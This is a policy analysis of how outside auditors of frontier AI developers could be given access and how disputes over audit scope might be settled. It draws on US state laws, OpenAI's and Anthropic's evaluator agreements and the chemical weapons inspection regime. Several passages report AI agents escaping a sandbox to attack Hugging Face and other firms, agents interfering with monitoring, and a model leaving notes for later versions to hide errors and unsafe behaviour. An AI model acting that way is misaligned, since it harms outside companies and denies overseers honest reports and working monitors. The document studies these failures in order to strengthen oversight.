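Small incidents may not matter to the audit. In a version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. One agent logging in to one server is far below the threshold, and the attack on Hugging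 Face was too, based on what is publicly known. The auditor could still examine the monitors involved if the developer relied on them to prevent a catastrophe, but a customer's complaint about ordinary harm would not give her a separate reason to examine them.

### Disclosure without an audit

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries cover models that the EU's definition may leave out. But an official who reads that the risk is low must rely on the developer's claim, and may not know which models or monitors the developer examined.

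New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Skadden says the Illinois law is generally similar to New York's and California's, except for its audit requirement. If the three laws stay similar, an Illinois audit could check much of what a developer tells the other two states. New York and California would not have to pay for an audit or define its scope, but they could not ask the auditor to examine anything Illinois had left out.

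In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 813, which proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors. As introduced, neither bill would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit. Approving auditors may keep out incompetent ones, but it doesn't determine what auditors may examine.

Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. The word "security" could greatly affect what these audits cover. An auditor following the payment-card approach to security would check who could tamper with the coding agent's scoring program but might never check what the program rewarded.

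### An auditor without a law

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord isn't binding, so a company would not break the law by keeping its auditor away from its training environment.

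An auditor of internal controls can examine much more than a model, because a company's controls may include its monitors, its rules for approving releases and its procedures for responding to alerts. As in a SOC 2 examination, the scope depends heavily on who selects the controls. A company could hire an auditor to review only who may download model weights, then truthfully announce that an external auditor had reviewed its internal controls. OpenAI has since tied some of its outside assessments to the accord, but the other signatories could choose different ones. Until they agree on a minimum scope, readers will have to compare the companies' audits one by one.

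### An investigation of the whole industry

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide probe that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have triggered it. The probe may therefore be less of a for-cause inquiry than its timing suggests.

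The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could start with developers' public claims and then check the evidence for them, much as an auditor would under the claim test. Unlike an auditor who sees only one company, it can also ask several developers how quickly their staff review flags and judge whether two days is unusually slow.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. No court has tested his allegations.

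California's suit against OpenAI starts from one incident but concerns most of the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Bonta also blames an internal culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are and of discouraging employees from speaking up.

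The two legal claims depend on different evidence. To show that OpenAI deceived people, the state has to compare the company's public statements with what it was doing, so almost any practice OpenAI has described could become relevant. To show a public nuisance, the state has to focus on the danger to outsiders, which makes the test environments and the monitoring relevant. Neither claim requires the state to establish why the model behaved as it did, so a court could rule that OpenAI should have contained its agents without finding out what their training had rewarded.

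The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret because it is used to describe different things. NPR quotes the complaint on a loss of control, CNA quotes Bonta on "80 known incidents", and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office on "at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that ignores a restriction inside its sandbox is out of control in some sense, but it hasn't attacked anyone. An auditor would want to know how many of the 80 reached another company's systems and whether they shared a cause. The right scope would be much smaller if most came from a single badly configured environment than if they came from 80 different ones.

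OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be targeting his company alone for a problem that all the major developers have found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards as part of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. The quoted parts of his reply don't address the number 80.

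The independent report's scope excluded the question of why the safeguards failed, which is close to the centre of the state's case. So OpenAI can use the report to show that it gave outsiders access, but not that its monitoring was reasonable.

Bonta's investigation also shows that legal power doesn't guarantee quick access. He opened it in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, by the time he sued, OpenAI had handed over only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with his office. If the complaint is accurate, three invited investigators learned more about the agents in six days than a state government did in about two months. However, OpenAI can send invited investigators home, while it will have to keep dealing with the state until the case ends.

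A win for the state could change OpenAI's infrastructure more than its models. Engadget reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation. Someone would then have to check whether OpenAI had complied, and would need access to the monitoring systems and test environments from the start.

The suit may make other developers more cautious about audits. The complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October disclosure that internal agents could interfere with the company's monitoring. A company that had never looked for this weakness would have had nothing to disclose. Mandatory audits like those in Illinois reduce this problem because developers can't decline them to avoid an awkward finding, though they can still try to keep the scope small.

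## What developers and evaluators have agreed

Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and the White House Accord isn't binding, so for now an outside evaluator's access to an American developer depends mostly on the contract the developer is willing to sign. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised broad access in September 2026. Anthropic has since given one evaluator roughly what it promised, while OpenAI's first contracts are much narrower.

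### The September promises

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. On the same day, Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea without committing to anything specific.

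Both companies also promised evaluators some freedom to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that Amodei wants evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

These phrases left a lot to negotiate. Employees of the same company can have very different levels of access. A salesperson at an AI developer, for example, presumably can't open the training data. An evaluator could also have complete control over her conclusions and still be required to delete the evidence for them.

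Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to stop anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Because the field is so small, the second idea would severely limit who could do the work. If it applied to whole organisations as well as individuals, METR couldn't work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI at once.

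Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

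### Starting from parts of the company, or from claims

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, published their design on 21 September, nine days after the promises. They want every embedded assessment to cover at least three areas:

- **Monitoring of internal agents:** whether monitors cover the activity that matters and reliably flag harm, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly.
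- **Security controls and permissions:** what restrictions the developer places on its internal agents, and whether the agents can get around them.
- **Model alignment:** whether models deceive people, exploit flaws in scoring or misbehave in similar ways at any stage from training onwards, and whether current methods of preventing this will keep working on more capable models.

They chose these areas because they consider the risks from a developer's own use of AI urgent, practical to assess now, and hard to assess from outside. They want evaluators to move on later to other subjects, such as the protection of model weights.

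They also specify that "employee-like" access should match that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. If the evaluator asked for anything else, their rule would require the developer to justify a refusal. In the coding-agent example, the three areas would include the sandbox, the monitor and the review team, and the question about training would probably bring in the scoring program. She would have to request evidence about the hosting company or the testing contractor. The design covers only a company's internal agents, so it wouldn't cover a complaint about a product unless staff used the same agent.

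Charnock and colleagues want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for responding, and would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. An evaluator who is already inside when something goes wrong can start work at once. But continuous work occupies evaluators, who are scarce. METR has fewer than 50 staff and six of them are at Anthropic, so a single placement uses more than 12% of the organisation. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them.

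Apollo Research organises its work by claims. In its pilot at OpenAI, it will examine whether models engage in "subversion", meaning covertly working against their developer's intentions, for example by weakening the controls on themselves or later models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, mentions a case OpenAI had published in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

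Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to engage in subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't bring it out.
3. Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

Apollo can test the first claim by comparing what training tasks rewarded with what the models did to earn the reward. If a scoring program gave full marks to a model that had switched off a monitor, the claim would be false. The second and third are harder to test because they are claims that something doesn't happen. Apollo can disprove either with one example but can only support them by showing that somebody looked hard enough. For the third, a short list of flags from OpenAI's monitors wouldn't be enough, since some internal traffic wasn't eligible for monitoring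 when METR looked in the summer.

The two designs would cover the coding agent differently. An agent that logs in to somebody else's server to fix a bug may be overstepping its task without secretly working against its developer, in which case Apollo's claims wouldn't cover it. They might not cover the two-day wait for a reviewer either, because the agent's reasoning could be detectable even while the flag sat in a queue. Charnock and colleagues ask about the queue directly. But Apollo can tell more easily when its audit is finished, and its readers will know exactly which statements it checked.

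### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. It listed checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with the staff responsible.

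Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Its six people will work in two stages and publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on the other three claims. For the first stage, they will get selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. They can also run their own tests. UA.News adds that they can see the rewards from reinforcement learning and any available reasoning text. Their access is limited to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods.

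METR is due to carry out two assessments. The first covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks and tests, and monitoring records, and it can run experiments to draw out bad behaviour. One aim is to find failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. The second would examine OpenAI's monitors again, after the summer pilot, but the two sides had agreed to it only preliminarily.

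Choosing the largest run prevents OpenAI from simply offering METR its best-behaved model, but it doesn't guarantee that METR will examine the run where a problem occurred. An evaluator with this access in May 2026 might have found the notes that agents were leaving for one another during training, but only if that run had been the largest.

Transluce will spend its six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are broad enough and good enough. It can also use some of its own tools and tests on the available models. OpenAI provides devices, workspace and computing power but doesn't pay Transluce, and it may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment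 with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces output. It will embed researchers at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer who wants an outsider to check OpenAI's claims shouldn't count it as an audit. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

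The four assessments cover much of the alignment area that Charnock and colleagues describe, and METR's second assessment would cover monitoring. They leave an obvious gap in security controls and permissions. None has sandboxes or permissions as its main stated subject, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox. An assessor may still find a sandbox or permissions weakness while studying something else.

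### Approved staff, attestations and withheld evidence

Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

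OpenAI has some reason to want a list, because it can choose people who know the subject and tell them what they may reveal, while other engineers get on with their work. But the employee with the most useful information may be someone neither side thought to include, such as a night-shift reviewer who noticed flags piling up. She would have to let her employer know that she had gone to the auditors, and many people in her position would probably say nothing.

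A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Apollo could look for a record of the check and, if it found no conclusive one, ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited the conclusions.

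The attestation rule protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes, which is useful when an employee describes somebody else's work. It works well for facts recorded in code or logs, but badly for pressure from managers, where the only evidence may be people's memories. In that case, the company decides whether to certify evidence against itself. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source if only a few approved employees knew about the skipped check.

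OpenAI can also withhold evidence from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable. The intellectual property ground is the most likely to cause trouble. A person who knew about earlier dealings with the developers told Reuters that information the developers regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The scoring program in the coding-agent example could be both a valuable trade secret and the cause of the customer's complaint.

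TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including data and logs that a developer might prefer to hide. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research says that someone has to see the training data to know whether a developer trained its model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Apollo accepted less access than it thinks is needed and called the pilot a first step, which seems reasonable as long as its reports explain the gap in access.

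### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October, while it was still finalising these contracts. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI first accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information outside the company's established procedures, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They didn't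 say what the breach was, and the company said it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers describe the firings differently. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter said he had been careful to remove sensitive details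 from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same information again, and the three researchers have reasons to defend themselves. Either way, an engineer who has read both accounts still doesn't know what she may safely tell an evaluator. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

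The approved-staff rule might help with this, because an employee on the list at least knows that she is allowed to talk. It would help more if the contract also specified the subjects she may discuss, named someone to ask when unsure, and protected her if she made an honest mistake. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, so it could easily put that in writing.

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, so it did not pull back completely.

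### The reaction to OpenAI's agreements

Many safety researchers were disappointed with the November agreements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors got real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and hadn't mentioned Altman's stronger promise, which suggested to him that the company was retreating from that promise.

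The complaint about Slack matters because messages can show what staff knew at the time, whereas people interviewed months later may have forgotten or may want to look better. An auditor trying to learn why OpenAI let a suspicious run continue after the alert of 27 June would want to read what the on-call staff wrote to one another that day. But Slack also contains private conversations and secrets unrelated to the audit, and employees who knew that outsiders could read everything might move their franker discussions elsewhere. Limiting access to messages about a particular incident, or to a particular team's channels, would avoid most of these problems. Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels among the things evaluators could use.

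The agreements also fall short of what METR wanted. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters story, reports that on 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo's and Transluce's terms do fairly well on openness. But Apollo must tell OpenAI before questioning staff, so private interviews are hardly possible.

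OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they can use a process to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

This is a fair defence of starting small, especially as Transluce already plans a second round, but a weaker one of the particular restrictions. There was no settled standard in November, but METR's proposals were a month old and Anthropic had already announced broader terms. The process for adding employees only partly helps, because OpenAI can see from each request where the inquiry is heading and can refuse it.

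### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is close to the benchmark that Charnock and colleagues had proposed three weeks earlier.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's approved-staff rule. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, although it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It is cautious about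 architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. For the same reason, METR keeps the team's work separate even from METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can insist on redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

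These terms apply only to the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrowly defined investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Anthropic's work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage.

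Tiers let a developer try out an evaluator before trusting her with its secrets. They also let the developer decide who gets promoted, so an evaluator in the first tier who hopes to reach the second may hesitate to write a harsh report. Even if she wrote one, the developer could stop her from publishing it. Fixed conditions for promotion, such as a clean security record, would give her less reason to hesitate.

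Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. METR seems to meet this standard, since Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies. Accenture seems to meet it less well. According to the same article, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint project to develop new safeguards, which gives Accenture a commercial reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

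METR's earlier terms show how much changed in October. On 20 October, it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, done under an agreement that predated the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto, because vetoed reviews don't get published.

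The table compares METR's new arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are known in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Selected alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training |
| People and time | Six people; Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
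| Evidence | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can see, with three main exclusions | Material on the agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, past transcripts, selected tests, safety case documents |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; others only once OpenAI is involved | Not mentioned in the published terms |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to what employees say unless Apollo can establish it | Editorial control, but redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

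Anthropic's arrangement with METR is wider on nearly every point. It would let METR follow a problem from one part of the company to another, which none of the assessors at OpenAI can do without asking for more access. But these terms are only on paper, and they won't be fully tested until METR wants to publish something that Anthropic would much rather keep quiet.

METR now has more freedom to publish at Anthropic than it had during its routine risk assessment earlier in 2026, which also covered Google and Meta.

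It is less clear how well any of these arrangements would handle a complaint about a particular product. If the coding agent in the example belonged to OpenAI, Apollo would have to show that the agent's login to the other server might be subversion, involved an agreed model and fell within the agreed period. METR's first assessment would help only if the agent came from the largest training run, and Transluce could ask for the relevant records but might not get them. If the agent belonged to Anthropic, METR's team could probably read the internal incident report and ask the reviewers why they took two days. But the team might not be able to read the session in which the agent logged in, because it took place in a customer's account and customer data is off limits. The developer should be able to lift that exclusion when the customer agrees, as a customer who has complained very likely would.

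## How a dispute over scope can be settled

Under OpenAI's agreements with its assessors, an auditor will usually have to give way when the company says that requested evidence is out of scope. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, has a much fuller procedure for such disputes. It sets a deadline for each step and determines in advance whose boundary will stand if the two sides never agree.

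The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body, checks that members of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* comply with it. Most of its inspections are routine visits to facilities that a government has declared. But a member that suspects another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in that country, declared or not, and Article IX of the convention requires the inspected state to permit it.

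### Who can stop an inspection

The challenger sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The request must describe the site, the rules the other state may have broken, and the information behind the suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, so abstaining has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead. Neither of the two states in the dispute may take part in the decision.

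If a factory owner objects to an inspection, an American safety inspector has to convince a judge before she can enter. Under the convention, the objectors instead have half a day to make the case against the inspection. The challenger mainly has to defend its request afterwards, when the Council reviews whether it abused its right and can consider making it bear some of the cost.

Investigating first makes sense when evidence could disappear while people argue. An AI contract could treat a competitor's complaint the same way. The auditor would investigate at once, and the competitor would pay for the work if it had invented the complaint.

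### A boundary that can't shrink

The challenger draws a line, called the requested perimeter, around the place it wants inspected. Under Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, this line must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence.

If the inspected state objects, it has 24 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to propose an alternative perimeter, which must include the whole of the requested one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expected Syria to propose a much narrower perimeter, but the annex doesn't allow that.

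A state might still want a larger perimeter, because it would give the state more places to hide things and keep inspectors further from a suspicious building. While the two sides negotiate, inspectors may take air and soil samples and use instruments in a band up to 50 metres wide just outside the perimeter, so a larger perimeter moves that band outward. To limit both advantages, the alternative perimeter should normally meet at least two of three conditions: it doesn't cover a significantly greater area than the requested one, it runs a short and uniform distance from it, or part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

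The table shows the latest time for each step at a place the state hasn't declared.

| Hours after the inspectors arrive in the country | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The state has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter |
| 24 | The state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed an alternative, and talks at the airport or other point of entry have ended |
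| 36 | The state has taken the inspectors to the agreed perimeter or, if there is none, to its own alternative, where they start watching the exits |
| 108 | After up to 72 more hours of talks, the alternative has become final, and inspectors have access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, 84 hours after access began, unless the state agrees to extend it |

The inspected state may win the argument about the perimeter, but by hour 108 it must still let the inspectors into the area that the challenger originally named, so it gains four and a half days at most. Syria had far more time in 2017, when the OPCW wanted to visit a research centre at Barzah under a separate decision. Greengarden notes that more than five weeks passed between the notice and the visit, long enough to move or hide a good deal.

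The procedure is quicker at a declared facility. If the requested perimeter lies within the one the state has declared, the boundary normally needs no negotiation, and the state must bring the inspectors there within 24 hours. At most declared facilities, the inspectors go in after a briefing of no more than three hours. A list of an AI developer's components could save time in the same way, because a developer that had described the monitor to the auditor months before could hardly dispute where it begins and ends.

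### What inspectors see inside the boundary

Since the outer line can't shrink, a state protects its secrets by limiting what inspectors see inside it. The convention calls this managed access. The state has to allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may take measures such as these:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering equipment and logging off computers
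- restricting the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical or a product of that chemical's breakdown
- asking inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of the buildings
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site

A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern by other means. If it has covered a machine, for example, it might lift part of the cover or let inspectors look into the room from the doorway. The nuclear rules allow such substitutes only when a state is "unable" to give access, while the chemical rules allow them more often.

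Inspectors are under restrictions too. They should start with the least intrusive method that is sufficient, and they may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation. They can't keep anything they later find to be irrelevant. Their report must describe how much access and cooperation they got and how far this allowed them to do their job.

Britain tested the procedure at its own government sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records a workshop at which John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the results. He had concluded that hosts can give inspectors some form of access to even the most sensitive building if they prepare the site carefully. He also warned hosts not to be too helpful, because inspectors had become suspicious and felt they were being led. The trials suggest that inspections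 can be compatible with secrecy, but the hosts were willing, so the trials provide little evidence of how the rules would work against a government with something to hide.

### Why nobody has requested one

The only evidence comes from trials, because no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms this. Members made no requests even though they often suspected violations. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites they linked to chemical weapons, including Barzah, without requesting a challenge inspection at any of them.

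Tucker expected politics, the protection of intelligence sources and the fear of retaliation to influence any decision to request an inspection. A government has to give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an informant. The accused country can respond by requesting an inspection of one of the challenger's military bases. Tucker also thought that a badly run first inspection could damage the convention, and that inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun", so a challenger may take these risks for an ambiguous result.

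According to Greengarden, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member is legally required to try every form of consultation before it can request an inspection. The European Union disagrees and seems to have the better argument, because the convention encourages consultation "without prejudice to" the right to request an inspection. The negotiators also changed an earlier draft that would have made consultation a duty.

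The OPCW emphasises that governments designed challenge inspections for a different political environment and that members have asked for other kinds of mission, such as those in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. But its report also describes practical obstacles. The 108-hour period starts when inspectors reach an official point of entry, and by May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated one.

Sudan's civil war is a recent case for comparing these explanations. In July 2026 the United States told the OPCW that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and demanded immediate, unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Sudan's government denies the allegation. By September several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification, the OPCW told The National (*Chemical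 weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer such a request.

More than ten weeks later, the OPCW was still waiting for the findings of Sudan's own investigation. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said her staff had received no detailed information about the allegations, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). Britain, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, again called on Sudan to finish that investigation and share the results. The United States had already rejected a national inquiry as a substitute for independent inspection. As far as is publicly known, neither Britain nor the United States has made the formal request that would start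 the time limits.

The need to protect intelligence may be part of the reason. Dallafior urged members to share evidence, confidentially if necessary, which suggests she thinks some are holding it back. But by then American newspapers had described photographs, videos and messages about the alleged programme, so a challenger could have given reasons without exposing an intelligence source. The OPCW can send other kinds of missions, but that doesn't explain much either, since it has apparently not sent one to investigate these allegations.

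The practical obstacles look more important in this case. Inspectors would have to work in a country at war, and the OPCW is short of money, largely because the United States, which demanded inspections most forcefully, is behind on its contributions. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget in November and would pause operational activities in December. Gregory Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, said in the article that the shortage would prevent new investigations, including one in Sudan.

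The right to request a challenge inspection doesn't seem to have deterred Syria, although a right that nobody uses can still deter people. After President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities found large quantities of chemical weapons that his government had never declared. No other member had requested a challenge inspection in the eleven years since Syria joined in 2013, though such an inspection might also have missed the weapons.

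Only member states, not the OPCW's own inspectors, can request a challenge inspection. If only rival AI developers could challenge one another, they would probably hesitate for the same reasons as states, especially the fear of retaliation. An auditor already inside the company has less to fear, because she has no AI model of her own for the developer to inspect and asking for more records is an ordinary part of her work. She may still worry about whether the developer will invite her back, so the contract should let her start the dispute procedure without anyone's permission.

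### From a fence to a log file

A perimeter on a map works well for a data centre, but most of what an AI auditor wants to see would need to be defined by a list of systems, records and dates. The rule that a boundary can't cut through a security fence would become a rule that it can't split a shared component. For example, if two products use the same queue of flags, a developer couldn't offer only half the queue.

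The duty to record departing vehicles would become a duty to stop deleting records, starting as soon as the auditor made her request, because software can delete a log in much less than 12 hours. Under the chemical rules, inspectors may examine goods vehicles leaving the site, but they can't search people or their private cars. That gap matters little for barrels of chemicals, but someone could carry a year of logs out in a pocket. Copying the logs at the start and keeping the copy where the developer can't alter it would protect them better than any check on people or vehicles leaving the site.

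Inspectors at a chemical site can use their own equipment to confirm that the state has brought them to the right place. An AI auditor needs a similar check, since she can't tell from a file alone which system produced it. She might run a harmless test herself and check that it appears in the logs.

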